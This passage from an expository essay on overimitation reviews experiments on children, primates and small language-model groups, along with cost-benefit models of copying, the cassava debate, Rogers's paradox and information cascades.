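*p*(*h*|*a*, *e*) ∝ *p*(*e*|*h*, *a*) × *p*(*a*|*h*) × *p*(*h*)

Here *a* is the sequence that the adult performed and *e* is its outcome. If she is trying things at random, every sequence is equally likely whichever hypothesis is true, so *p*(*a*|*h*) doesn't affect what the learner infers. A helpful teacher is more likely to choose demonstrations that lead the learner to the right hypothesis.

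In a simpler case, an adult operates control A on a box, then control B, and a sticker comes out. At first, the child thinks it equally likely that both controls are necessary or that B alone is enough. If the adult was trying controls at random, the demonstration is not evidence for either possibility, and the probability that both are necessary stays at one half.

Suppose instead that the adult knows the box and wants a sticker. If both controls are necessary, she has to use both. If B is enough, she could use B alone or A and then B, and *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers* (Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum, 2020) models her as choosing between these at random. Seeing her use both is then twice as likely if both are necessary. Her deliberate action is therefore evidence of its own usefulness, and it raises the probability that both controls are necessary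 from one half to two thirds.

Now suppose she is teaching and shows only sequences that work. If B were enough, using B alone would make the child certain of that, while using both controls would leave the child's probability for it at one half. A teacher who chooses between the two sequences in proportion to those probabilities would use both controls only one time in three. Seeing her use both therefore raises the child's probability that both are necessary from one half to three quarters. It rises further if the child assumes that the teacher expects this reasoning. The full model covers many more hypotheses, and its teacher can also show sequences that fail.

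Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, found that the same assumption limits what children discover. They gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes that squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a hidden mirror. Children whom an adult taught about the squeaker found an average of 0.7 of the other three functions. The average was 1.2 when the adult seemed to make the toy squeak by accident, and 1.3 when she began a lesson but broke off right after the squeak, saying she had forgotten to write something down.

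The interrupted lesson began with the same words as the full one, so the difference is unlikely to come from the pedagogical cues alone. A teacher who finishes a lesson has presumably shown everything important, but one who leaves halfway through may not have. Children who assume a finished lesson is complete learn quickly what the teacher shows them, but are less likely to discover what she leaves out.

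Children do not need pedagogical cues to copy. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* reviews the mixed evidence on the effect of these cues. In one study, 14-month-olds copied an odd action more often from an adult who communicated with them, while in another, five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult communicated with them. The zoo visitors copied someone who never addressed them. This is consistent with the model, because an adult who seems to know what she is doing provides some evidence even when she is not teaching.

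Whether the demonstrator seems knowledgeable may matter more. In *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, adults overimitated even under time pressure with money at stake, but fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was a fellow participant, who probably knew no more about the task than they did. People may also feel less obliged to follow a fellow participant, so this result does not show that inference alone explains the difference.

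### Toddlers and capuchins

A more direct test of the model would vary both the adult's behaviour and how plausible it is that her action has an effect. In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) did this with 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. The demonstrator performed two actions, and a reward followed.

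Tecwyn and colleagues, who used the same task with toddlers, describe the design and the older children's results. The first action took place either on the box that dispensed the sticker or on a separate box beside it. The demonstrator either seemed unaware of what she was doing, acted deliberately without communicating, or addressed the child and demonstrated what to do. Children aged three to five performed both actions on 67% of the occasions when they got a sticker. When the demonstrator acted deliberately without communicating, they were less likely to copy the first action if it took place on the separate box. After a teaching demonstration, they copied the first action even when it took place on the separate box.

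This result goes further than the musical toy experiment, because the children could see that the boxes were separate and still gave more weight to the teacher's behaviour. It also suggests that the limit Lyons and colleagues found is not absolute. A gap between two objects makes it less plausible that one affects the other, but a clear enough signal from a teacher can still persuade children that it does.

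The capuchins' copying also depended on the plausibility of the action and the demonstrator's communicative cues. But based on their models, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues suggest that only the children may have interpreted those cues as teaching. A cue can affect an animal in simpler ways, for example by drawing its attention to the box. If this interpretation is correct, it helps explain why children copy more than other primates do. But capuchins are monkeys, only distantly related to chimpanzees, so the result can't establish why Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees ignored the top of the clear box.

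The toddlers behaved very differently from the older children. Forty-two of them, aged 18 to 30 months, copied the first action only 12% of the times they got a sticker. They copied it more when it was on the same box, but whether the adult was teaching made no significant difference. Tecwyn and colleagues suggest that children may need to understand other people's minds better before they can reason about a teacher's intentions. This would help explain why overimitation increases so much after age two.

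The toddlers' results also have a simpler explanation. In the best-fitting model, they very strongly expect a single action to be enough. Children who almost always leave out the first action have little opportunity to show whether teaching affects them. A model of a learner who understood teaching fitted the toddlers' behaviour almost as well.

### Children who have seen a shorter way

If children copy useless actions because they think the actions may be necessary, they should behave differently after seeing someone succeed without them. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested this with 61 children aged about five and a comparison group of 28 who saw no demonstration. They also tested whether it mattered if the children liked the demonstrator.

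Each child first coloured pictures with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Then either the unkind adult or the kind one performed four useless actions before using a magnetic rod to take a marble out of a clear box. Two of the actions were pushing a lever and a button on the box, and the other two, such as clapping, didn't involve touching it. The child then had a turn alone. Next, the other adult took out a marble without any useless actions, and the child had another turn alone.

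Children's estimated probability of copying a useless action fell from 43.6% on the first turn to 17.7% on the second, as the inference account predicts. On the first turn, they copied the unkind adult about as much as the kind one, which suggests that affection was not their main reason for copying. They were also much more likely to copy actions that touched the box (55.8%) than those that did not (9.6%). Curiosity probably explains part of this difference, since half of the children in the comparison group pushed the lever without having seen anyone do it.

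Some copying remained on the second turn, but this does not by itself refute the model. The model treats a longer sequence as another possible cause and does not penalize extra effort. With the prior that best fitted Buchsbaum and colleagues' data, it predicts that a learner who saw ABC succeed and then C succeed alone would still choose ABC about 15% of the time.

The remaining copying would be harder for the model to explain if it depended on who had shown the useless actions. Schleihauf and Hoehl found some sign that it did: on the second turn, children performed more useless actions than the comparison group only if the kind adult had demonstrated them. But the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the evidence for loyalty to the kind adult is weak.

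Schleihauf and Hoehl favour a compromise in which children use two kinds of thinking. When an action looks like part of operating a machine, children copy it quickly without asking what it is for. When an action plainly does nothing, or when they have seen a shorter way, they stop to consider whether to copy it, and social motives can then influence the decision.

Other evidence shows more clearly that beliefs about causes don't fully explain copying. Schleihauf and Hoehl cite work in which children who had seen a more efficient method kept performing the useless actions while the person who had demonstrated them stayed in the room. The students who nearly stopped copying once they thought the session was over are a similar case, since the end of the session gave them no new information about how the box worked.

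## Copying as following norms and joining a group

A child may know that tapping a box does nothing and tap it anyway, because she thinks this is how people do it or because she wants to be like the adult who showed her. Adults also follow norms like this. Clinking glasses does nothing to the drink, but a guest who refuses to do it during a toast breaks a social norm. On this view, children who copy useless steps may understand the box as well as the chimpanzees that skip them.

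### Norms and affiliation

Kenward and colleagues applied the idea of norms to overimitation in 2011, and Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy developed it further. They argue that children see a demonstration as showing how an activity ought to go. Hoehl and colleagues explain that whether a step seems necessary depends on what the child thinks the activity is. Suppose an adult taps a box, opens its door and takes out a toy. If a child thinks the activity is just getting the toy, any method that works is fine, and tapping is a waste of time. If she thinks the tap is part of the activity, then anyone who leaves it out has done it wrong, even if they get the toy.

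Many children's games work this way. A child who only wants to reach the far end of a row of chalk squares should walk, but a child playing hopscotch has to hop. Hopping is equally slow in both cases, so whether a copied step is an error depends on what the child is trying to do, which an experimenter cannot simply assume.

According to the affiliation account, which Over and Carpenter helped develop, children copy to bond with the demonstrator. They want to be like her and want her to like them. Copying for these reasons doesn't require any belief about rules.

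Both accounts predict that children will copy steps they know to be useless. If children copy to affiliate, their copying should depend on who the demonstrator is and how much they want a bond with her, whereas if they copy to follow a norm, it should depend on whether the actions look like a convention. Children following a norm should also object when someone else leaves a step out.

### Children who know better

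In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh and colleagues used objects that were hard to misunderstand. Ninety-four children aged five to eight watched an adult build a tower of blocks, fold a paper fan and take toy animals out of three simple boxes. Each demonstration included one needless step, such as stroking a box twice or turning a block in a full circle before placing it. Although an experimenter then asked each child to do the task as quickly as possible, 62% copied at least one needless step.

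The silliness ratings mentioned earlier come from this study. Children afterwards rated the step on a five-point scale, with a smartly dressed man at the sensible end and a clown at the silly end. Those who had copied the step rated it sillier than those who had not, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and performing the step may have changed what they thought of it. Still, if they had copied the step because they thought it was necessary, they should have rated it less silly than the other children did.

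Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds about their reasons before they took a turn. According to Marsh and colleagues, only 10% gave a causal reason for the useless step, and the rest could not justify it. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Hoehl and colleagues report that many of the children were unsure whether the step was necessary, and a child who is unsure has a practical reason to copy it.

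Experiments are more convincing when the copied actions could not have caused the outcome. Hoehl and colleagues describe one by Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins (2015), in which the adult performed the unnecessary actions after she had already achieved her goal. Children still copied them at high rates.

Nielsen and Blank (2011) gave all the children the same evidence about how a box worked but varied which adult stayed with them. Children watched two adults retrieve a reward from the box, one with unnecessary actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the child the box. Children performed the unnecessary actions if the adult who had demonstrated them stayed, but omitted them if she left.

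Beliefs about how the box works can't explain this difference, because all the children had seen both methods succeed. The result fits the affiliation account well, since the children used the same method as the person in front of them. But it doesn't rule out the norm account, because the adult who hands over a toy may also seem to decide how the game is played.

### Rules that apply to everyone

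The best evidence that children copy to follow norms comes from how they react when others skip a step. In studies by Kenward (2012) and Keupp and colleagues, children watched a puppet take its turn and often objected, unprompted, when it left out the useless step. Hoehl and colleagues note that such protests can continue even after the goal has been reached. A child who merely believed the step was needed to reach the goal would have no reason to complain once the puppet had reached it.

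Children objected more, and copied more themselves, when the adult presented the sequence as a conventional activity, for instance by naming it, than when she presented it as a way to get a result.

The affiliation account can explain the protests only by also assuming that the child thinks the demonstrator wants everyone to do the task her way, and that it is the child's job to make sure they do. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who thinks this already treats the step as something people ought to do.

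Children do not always follow these apparent rules. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues, performing the useless step made the experimenter lose a valuable item. Children then copied the step less often and changed how they criticized the puppet. They seem to have weighed the rule of the game against a more important rule about not harming others. Hoehl and colleagues count this result against affiliation as a complete explanation, but their argument is less persuasive here because a child who wants an adult to like her has an obvious reason not to lose the adult's belongings.

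Some experiments support different accounts depending on what the children thought they were doing. Lyons and colleagues (2011) had children race an orangutan puppet to retrieve a reward. The children kept losing because they stuck to an inefficient method. This might mean they could not give up a false belief about the box. Hoehl and colleagues suggest the children may instead have thought the steps were part of the race and the puppet was breaking the rules.

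Telling children that something is a rule does not always make them copy more. In *Watch me*, Bach and Pauen (2026) tested 160 German children aged four and five with a cookie in a clear screw-top jar. Some children saw an unfamiliar experimenter open the jar in a laboratory, and others saw their own caregiver open it at home. In each setting, the adult used either normative or neutral language. Normative language increased copying in the laboratory but not at home, and neither the setting nor the language had a significant effect by itself.

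The study changed the place and the demonstrator together, so it can't show which mattered. Perhaps children already know how their own family opens jars, but with a stranger they have to rely mostly on what she says. If so, laboratory studies probably exaggerate how much such language affects copying in everyday life.

### Being like the demonstrator

Most of the evidence that children copy to affiliate comes from studies that change the relationship between the child and the demonstrator. In the study with the blocks and boxes, children who watched the adult in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five needless steps, compared with 1.2 for those who watched her on video. She had moved out of sight before the child's turn, so her watching did not cause the difference. Marsh and colleagues attribute it to the greater opportunity for social interaction in person.

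Marsh and colleagues also varied whether the demonstrator made eye contact just before the needless step. If eye contact strengthens a social bond, it should have increased copying. But it had no overall effect, and older children copied less after it. The researchers suggest that eye contact may have made these children think about the step and notice that it was pointless, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

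Other studies have looked at children's fear of exclusion. Over and Carpenter (2009) found that children copied more faithfully after watching a scene in which someone was left out. But their measure also included the child's choice of tool and whether she performed the useful action, so only part of it concerned overimitation. *I wanna be like you* (Dragon and Poulin-Dubois, 2025) cites a newer study in which younger preschoolers also copied more after exclusion, while older ones copied more after being included in a ball game.

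Findings on group membership are similarly mixed. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois cite an experiment in which preschoolers were more likely to overimitate someone on their own "team". Schleihauf and Hoehl cite another in which arbitrary groups did not affect whether children kept using the useless steps after seeing a shorter method.

Dragon and Poulin-Dubois looked for a link between overimitation and preference for one's own group in 73 infants between 16 and 21 months old. An experimenter opened three boxes, adding one useless step each time, such as tapping the lid. About 41% of the infants copied at least one useless step, but the average across all infants was only 16% of the steps. In a separate task, a woman and a humanoid robot on a screen each seemed to offer the infant the same plush animal. The researchers treated reaching for the woman's toy as a sign of preference for the infant's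 own group. This preference was not significantly related to overimitation (r = −0.12).

This is weak evidence against the affiliation account. The infants reached for the robot's toy about as often as the woman's, so the task may have measured curiosity about robots more than group preference. The study also did not vary who demonstrated the boxes. A child might copy people she wants to befriend without generally preferring humans to robots.

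### When demonstrators disagree

Outside the laboratory, children often see people do the same thing in different ways. The way they choose to copy can show whether they care more about how the object works or about who showed them.

Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments that Hoehl ran with Zettersten and others in 2014. The procedure was much like the later one with the kind and unkind adults. Five-year-olds had one turn alone after seeing the long method and another after a second adult showed the short one. In the 2014 experiments, some of the adults had played a warm-up game with the child and spoke to her during the demonstration, while others were strangers who never spoke to her or looked at her.

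On the first turn, children copied the useless actions about equally often whether or not the adult had communicated with them. On the second turn, they switched to the short method if the second adult communicated with them. But if a communicative adult had taught them the long method and a stranger showed the short one, they kept doing the useless actions.

If these children watched the stranger carefully, they had just seen that the extra actions were unnecessary. They may have kept performing them because they thought the friendly adult had taught them the proper way to do it and the stranger did not know it. They may also have wanted to be like the friendly adult, although she was no longer in the room. It is also possible that children pay less attention to someone who ignores them, so some may have missed what the stranger left out.

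Evans, Laland and colleagues (2017), in *Selective copying of the majority*, tested the influence of numbers. They recruited 252 children aged four to six at British science centres and gave them a clear box with a sticker inside. Most of the children first watched a video in which four women took turns to get the sticker out. The useless step was to slide a door open and closed twice before releasing the sticker. The researchers varied how many of the women performed it:

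| Women who performed the useless step | Children who performed it on their first turn |
|---|---|
| All four | 86% |
| Three of four | 41% |
| One of four | 14% |
| No demonstration | 16% |

*Results from Evans and colleagues.*

When just one woman left out the step, children copied it half as often. But when the women used two equally efficient methods, 76% of the children chose the one that three of the four had used. Children showed no such preference for the majority's method when it wasted effort.

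The majority still seems to have had some influence. The 41% who copied the three women is well above the 16% who performed the step without a demonstration, and is statistically compatible with an even split between the two methods. Evans and colleagues also had the woman in the minority demonstrate her method three times, so that children saw each method equally often. Copying therefore rose from 14% to 41% when more people performed the step, even though the children saw it the same number of times.

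This is hard to explain if children care only about how the box works, because one success without the step shows that it is unnecessary. Evans and colleagues suggest that unanimous demonstrators create pressure to do things the accepted way, and that one dissenter greatly reduces that pressure. The effect of age supports this explanation. Overimitation usually increases with age when all the demonstrators agree, but when the women in this study disagreed, older children were initially less likely than younger ones to copy the useless step.

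Evans and colleagues conclude that children are broadly "optimal" imitators. This seems generous if the children cared only about getting the sticker, since two fifths of them copied a step they had just seen someone do without. If they also wanted to fit in, it is harder to say what the best choice would have been.

### Several motives at once

Most researchers now accept that no single motive explains all overimitation. Over and Carpenter (2012) proposed that what a child copies depends on her goal at the time. She copies selectively when she wants to learn how to get a result, but faithfully when she wants to get on with the demonstrator. She also copies faithfully when she wants to learn the social rules of the situation, which is the motive the norm account describes.

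This helps explain why most children copied the hand gestures in the bonobo study but few copied the useless action on Lyons's disconnected container. Hoehl and colleagues point out that Lyons's team left the children alone and discouraged needless actions, while the experimenter in the gesture study stayed in the room. Children may therefore need a social reason to copy an action that clearly has no effect, but not to copy one that looks like part of operating a machine. Schleihauf and Hoehl propose something similar in their account of two kinds of thinking.

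A child's prior knowledge also affects which goal she adopts. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which five-year-olds first saw only the efficient method and then performed none of the useless actions. After a second adult demonstrated the useless actions, some children added a few of them, but the group as a whole performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Perhaps the first adult had shown them that the goal was to get the reward.

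Marsh and colleagues note that studies supporting automatic causal encoding have tested children under five. They suggest that beliefs about causes may drive copying at that age, and that social motives become more important later.

These combined accounts can explain almost any result after the fact, by assigning a social goal to a child who copies and a learning goal to one who doesn't. Marsh and colleagues raise this problem when they say it is not yet clear how children adopt a goal or what makes them switch. A useful theory has to predict the goal from something other than the copying itself. An audience, normative wording and agreement among demonstrators are reasonable candidates, but Bach and Pauen's result suggests that even these do not predict it everywhere.

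### Norms and habits among language models

A language model that joins a group similarly has to work out which of the members' habits the group requires. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a small model join two others in discussing difficult exam questions. The two established members followed an arbitrary, unstated norm, such as including a particular symbol or writing the invented word "plok" instead of "therefore". They shared their reasoning with the newcomer if it followed the norm, and otherwise answered only "No response."

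The newcomer mostly failed to learn the norm from transcripts of past discussions alone. It did better when a separate component, also built on a language model, studied the transcripts and edited the newcomer's messages. The researchers then gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce. Systems that were better at following the norm also copied more of these habits. One system described what it took to be the rule as the required symbol plus three irrelevant habits.

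By contrast, when only one of four women had shown a step, children in the study by Evans and colleagues performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. The comparison with the models is not entirely fair, however, because in one version of the system the component's task was to make the newcomer's messages consistent with the transcripts, which strongly encourages copying everything. Versions that took into account which messages the group had rejected copied fewer of the irrelevant habits.

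Wynn and colleagues also made copying a disadvantage, as Keupp and colleagues had done with children. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. With the best-performing model in the editing component, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the systems kept copying the habits despite the disadvantage. This is plausible, but a tight word limit alone could explain some of the drop. They also tested mostly small models, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

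## When copying errors pays, and when it does harm

Copying a doubtful step usually takes little time or effort. Tapping a box, for example, takes about a second. But leaving out a step that matters can ruin the whole task, so a learner who can't tell whether a step matters may do better to copy it, even if it is probably useless.

### The cost rule

Suppose a step costs *c* to perform, the probability that it is needed is *p*, and leaving out a needed step causes a loss of *L*. A learner who copies the step always pays *c*. If she leaves it out, she loses nothing when it is useless and *L* when it is needed, so her average loss is *pL*. Copying is cheaper when:

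*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*

If a step takes 5 seconds and failure loses the learner 10 minutes, copying the step is worthwhile when the chance that it's needed is above 5/600, or about 0.8%, so a learner who is 99% sure that the step is useless should still copy it.

The threshold for copying a step rises if the step takes more time or effort, or if failure does less harm. With a simple puzzle box, a learner who leaves out a needed step can usually just try again. If a failed attempt wastes 20 seconds, she should copy a 5-second step only when the chance that it is needed is above 25%. By this standard, the chimpanzees that ignored the top of the clear box behaved sensibly. The children who copied the useless steps behaved sensibly only if they thought those steps were fairly likely to matter, or had social reasons to copy them.

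Repetition makes testing more attractive, because a learner who finds out that a step is useless can leave it out from then on. Suppose she will do the task *n* times. Copying the step every time costs *nc*. Alternatively, she can leave it out once and see what happens. If the step is needed, she loses *L* and then performs it on the other *n* − 1 occasions. If it isn't, she never pays for it again. Copying every time is better only when:

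*p* > *nc* / (*L* + (*n* − 1)*c*)

| Situation | Copy if the chance that the step is needed is above |
|---|---|
| 5-second step, failure costs 10 minutes, task done once | 0.8% |
| Same, but failure costs 20 seconds | 25% |
| Same as the first, but the step takes 2 minutes | 20% |
| Same as the first, but the learner does the task 10 times | 7.8% |
| Same as the first, but the learner does the task 100 times | 46% |

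*Thresholds from the cost rule. The last two rows assume that a single test reveals whether the step is needed.*

If the learner can't see the damage when it happens, she learns nothing by testing whether the step is needed. She leaves it out, sees no harm and keeps leaving it out, losing an average of *pL* each time. The threshold therefore stays at *c*/*L* however often she does the task.

When a demonstrator is unreliable, the demonstration is weaker evidence that the step is needed, which lowers *p*, and the step may also do harm. If performing the step has a probability *q* of causing a loss *H*, copying is worthwhile only when *pL* > *c* + *qH*. Suppose that either kind of failure wastes 10 minutes, and the 5-second step has a 2% chance of being needed and a 1.5% chance of being harmful. The learner then loses an average of 14 seconds by copying the step and 12 by omitting it, so it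 should omit the step.

This danger is small with a puzzle box, because the child has just seen the whole sequence work. The rule therefore supports copying useless steps from a successful demonstrator much more strongly than copying answers that may be wrong.

### Children who leave sweets on the table

Children in overimitation experiments seldom lose much by copying. Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Do children imitate even when it is costly?*, gave children a task in which copying could lose them most of a reward. In a video, an adult arranged four marshmallows in a square, laid craft sticks across them and placed a fifth marshmallow on top. The adult then picked up the top marshmallow with two sticks, put it in a bag and left the rest. The 97 children, aged four to six, could use the same materials however they wanted and take home any marshmallows they bagged. Over two rounds,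 a child who copied exactly would get two marshmallows out of ten.

Of the children who saw no demonstration, 40% took all ten, compared with 14% of those who heard that the adult was "building a tower" and 19% of those who heard that the adult was "collecting marshmallows". Only the difference between the tower group and the no-demonstration group was statistically significant.

Children missed out on marshmallows mainly because they stopped where the adult stopped. Those who took every marshmallow copied the building steps about as closely as the others, then pulled the tower apart. Those who left it standing may have valued a finished tower more than the sweets. Many children were also reluctant to take marshmallows in the first place, since around half of those who saw no demonstration took few or none.

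Zhao and colleagues list five earlier studies in which children copied less faithfully when copying had a bad consequence, and two in which they kept copying. The consequences ranged from losing a race to damaging somebody's belongings, so the studies are hard to compare.

### Cassava and the case for fidelity

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, gives the best-known argument for faithful copying in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The University of Notre Dame teaching essay *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces much of the relevant chapter. His main example is cassava, also called manioc, a starchy root that feeds many people in the tropics. "Bitter" varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when eaten.

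The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon have an elaborate way of making bitter cassava safe to eat. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but let the starch and fibre sit for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother tried to save time. She might reasonably assume that the traditional method was meant to remove the bitter taste, and find that a much shorter procedure did so. Boiling reduces the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, so her family would seem fine. But enough cyanide would remain to cause chronic poisoning, which can lead to goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. The symptoms would appear years later, and she would have little reason to connect them with the steps she skipped. She would also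 probably never have seen chronic poisoning, because the traditional method prevents it.

In the cost rule, *c* is large, but *L* is far larger and testing is useless. The procedure is also causally opaque, so the mother can't work out *p* by looking at it. Henrich argues that natural selection favoured people who trusted inherited practices over their own judgement in such situations. If so, overimitation in the laboratory is a by-product of a generally useful tendency.

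In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin question whether the Tukanoans need this kind of faith. The laborious early steps remove most of the cyanide, and people can easily tell that the food tastes less bitter and doesn't make them violently ill. Only the final wait removes the residue that causes chronic poisoning, and waiting takes little effort.

The wait may have a noticeable benefit too. Mercier and Morin wrote to Darna Dufour, the researcher whose cyanide measurements Henrich had used. She replied that the delay improves fermentation, which gives the bread a taste more like sourdough and a texture people prefer. She added that people often commented on how well a woman made bread, so a mother who skipped the wait might hear complaints at the next meal.

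Mercier and Morin acknowledge that the Tukanoans might instead have kept the wait out of conformity and come to like the taste because they grew up with it. Mercier and Morin suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. If those people also preferred the fermented kind, there would be less need to explain the wait by blind copying.

Other evidence suggests that people in the Amazon did more than follow instructions. According to The Conversation's *Cassava*, they kept track of varieties and selected those with useful characteristics. The Tukanoans also have access to low-cyanide cassava and could avoid much of the danger by growing it. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) investigated whether the Tukanoans prefer the bitter kinds partly because these give more reliable harvests.

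A reader who commented on Mercier and Morin's essay described a case where people did skip the processing. In 1981 the physician Hans Rosling investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, though nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. After a terrible harvest, farmers sold their processed cassava at record prices, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the field. Mercier replied that these seemed to be acute symptoms, which people can connect with their food more easily. The case still supports Henrich's point that when a precaution works, people don't see the harm it prevents. It also shows that people may abandon a precaution when it becomes much harder to follow.

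The cassava example is therefore weaker evidence for blind copying than its fame suggests. But the cost rule does not depend on it, because any step with a rare or delayed benefit, such as washing hands before preparing food, raises the same problem for a learner who judges by immediate results.

### Improvement without understanding

Henrich's argument also depends on good procedures developing without anyone understanding them. Researchers in France tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide inwards or outwards. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on whether the wheel was balanced.

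Students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and then the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Their understanding did not improve. On a ten-question test about which of two wheels would be faster, the first students averaged 4.6 and the fifth 4.5.

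In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a correct theory of one factor tended to explore only that factor, and they did better on test questions about it but worse on questions about the other.

Technology can evidently improve when people make small changes and keep the ones that work. But this only partly supports faithful copying, because the students altered the wheel and learned its exact speed after every attempt. The Tukanoan mother in Henrich's example has no comparable measure of chronic poisoning, so in her case a useful change might take many more generations to spread.

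### Why copying can spread without helping anyone

A strategy that helps one learner may not help a population. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model in which copying spreads by natural selection but leaves average success unchanged.

The model has two kinds of individual. Some learn for themselves, which takes effort but always leads them to the right behaviour. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort, but the behaviour they copy may be out of date because the environment sometimes changes.

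In a simplified version, the right behaviour is worth 1, learning it alone costs 0.2, and there is a 10% chance in each generation that the environment changes and makes all the old behaviour wrong. Individual learners always get 0.8. If a fraction *s* of the population copies, the average payoff to a copier is:

0.9(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.9*s*)

When copiers are rare, their average payoff is about 0.9, because nearly everyone they might copy has learned the right behaviour recently. Individual learners get less than this, so copiers become more common. They then increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be several changes out of date. Once copiers make up about 56% of the population, their average payoff has fallen to 0.8 and they stop spreading. Everybody now gets 0.8 on average, as they did before anyone copied.

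This result became known as Rogers's paradox, because learning from others seems to have helped humans greatly. Gelpi and Buchsbaum (2022), in *Children as cultural explorers*, cite it to argue that copying has to be selective to be an advantage. In Rogers's model, copiers never check what they copy, and individual learners can always find the right answer alone. Neither assumption fits the stranded Arctic explorers that Gelpi and Buchsbaum describe. In their account, European expeditions trapped in the ice often died even when they had time and supplies, while those who learned from the local Inuit survived.

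Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed a solution in 2007. Their "critical learners" copy first, and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. With the numbers above, a population of critical learners would copy the right behaviour 90% of the time and learn for themselves the other 10%, which would lower their payoff by 0.2 each time. Their average payoff would be 0.98, compared with 0.8 in Rogers's model.

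This calculation assumes that they can recognize every failure without reducing their payoff. If they noticed only one wrong behaviour in ten, mistakes would build up over the generations and their average payoff would fall to about 0.52. They would then do better to learn everything alone, if they could. Critical learning is therefore a good strategy when failures are easy to see, as with boxes and tools, but a poor one when harm is delayed, as with slow poisons. It also corrects wrong answers more readily than useless steps, since a learner who succeeds despite the useless steps has no reason to be dissatisfied.

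### A tournament of copying strategies

In a computer tournament reported in 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues compared a much wider range of strategies. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for simulated agents that could perform any of 100 actions, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In each round an agent could try a new action to learn its payoff, observe what others were doing, or perform an action it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only by performing known actions, and observation was prone to error.

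Strategies that relied heavily on copying did best, even when learning alone carried no extra penalty. Most theorists had expected a mix of copying and individual learning to win. The winner, "discountmachine", learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information.

Copying worked well because agents usually performed the best action they knew. An agent that observed others therefore saw actions they had already selected, whereas one that tried something at random would probably find a poor action. Human demonstrators filter their behaviour in a similar way when they show a method that has worked for them. This filter is weaker if they have never compared the method with an alternative or can't tell whether it worked.

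Rogers's problem partly remained in the tournament. Strategies that only copied could outcompete strategies that mixed the two kinds of learning, and the resulting population could have a lower average payoff. A copier benefits from other agents' exploration without contributing any of its own, so the best strategy for an individual may be bad for the group.

### How a group locks into an error

Copying can also lead a group to settle on a mistake even when everyone reasons well. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, six of one colour and four of the other, and people take turns to guess which colour is in the majority. Each person draws one ball, puts it back and announces a guess. Everyone hears the earlier guesses but sees only their own draw. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own draw.

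If the first two people say "red", the third should say "red" even if she drew green, because two red draws outweigh her one green. The fourth person realizes that the third would have said "red" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess and is in the same position she was. From then on everybody says "red", whatever they draw. Economists call this an information cascade.

When 60% of the balls are green, the chance that the first two people both draw red is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The chance that both draw green is 36%. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. So about 31% of groups, or 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), eventually lock into the wrong answer, however many people take part.

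The same people could do far better by sharing their draws. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, calculate that someone who saw 152 draws from such an urn would guess correctly more than 99% of the time. In a cascade, a hundred people who agree may be relying on just two draws. If they had guessed separately, their errors would have been independent, but copying gives them a shared error that averaging over many demonstrators can't remove.

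### When moderate imitation helps

Agranov and colleagues used the same urn to test whether people benefit from seeing others' choices when those choices contain no new information. Groups of eight guessed the majority colour over 20 rounds, and each person got a new draw after every guess. In one condition, 82 people saw all their group's draws. In another, 152 people also saw everyone's past guesses.

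An ideal Bayesian, who weighs evidence perfectly, would ignore the other players' guesses, because she could count the balls herself and would learn nothing more from the guesses. Yet people who saw the guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often, though the difference was only weakly significant. The settings also differed, since everyone who saw only the draws took part online, while some of those who saw the guesses were in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratory and online groups in the condition that used both.

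Imitation probably helped because people make mistakes when they weigh evidence. When the numbers of red and green draws were close, 73% of choices matched the evidence if people saw only the draws, and 79% did if they also saw other people's guesses. When one colour was far ahead, people largely ignored others' guesses.

Agranov and colleagues describe this behaviour with a simple model, in which a player looks at the draws and at one other player's last guess. The probability that she chooses red is:

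1 / (1 + exp(−(β*S* + γ*A*)))

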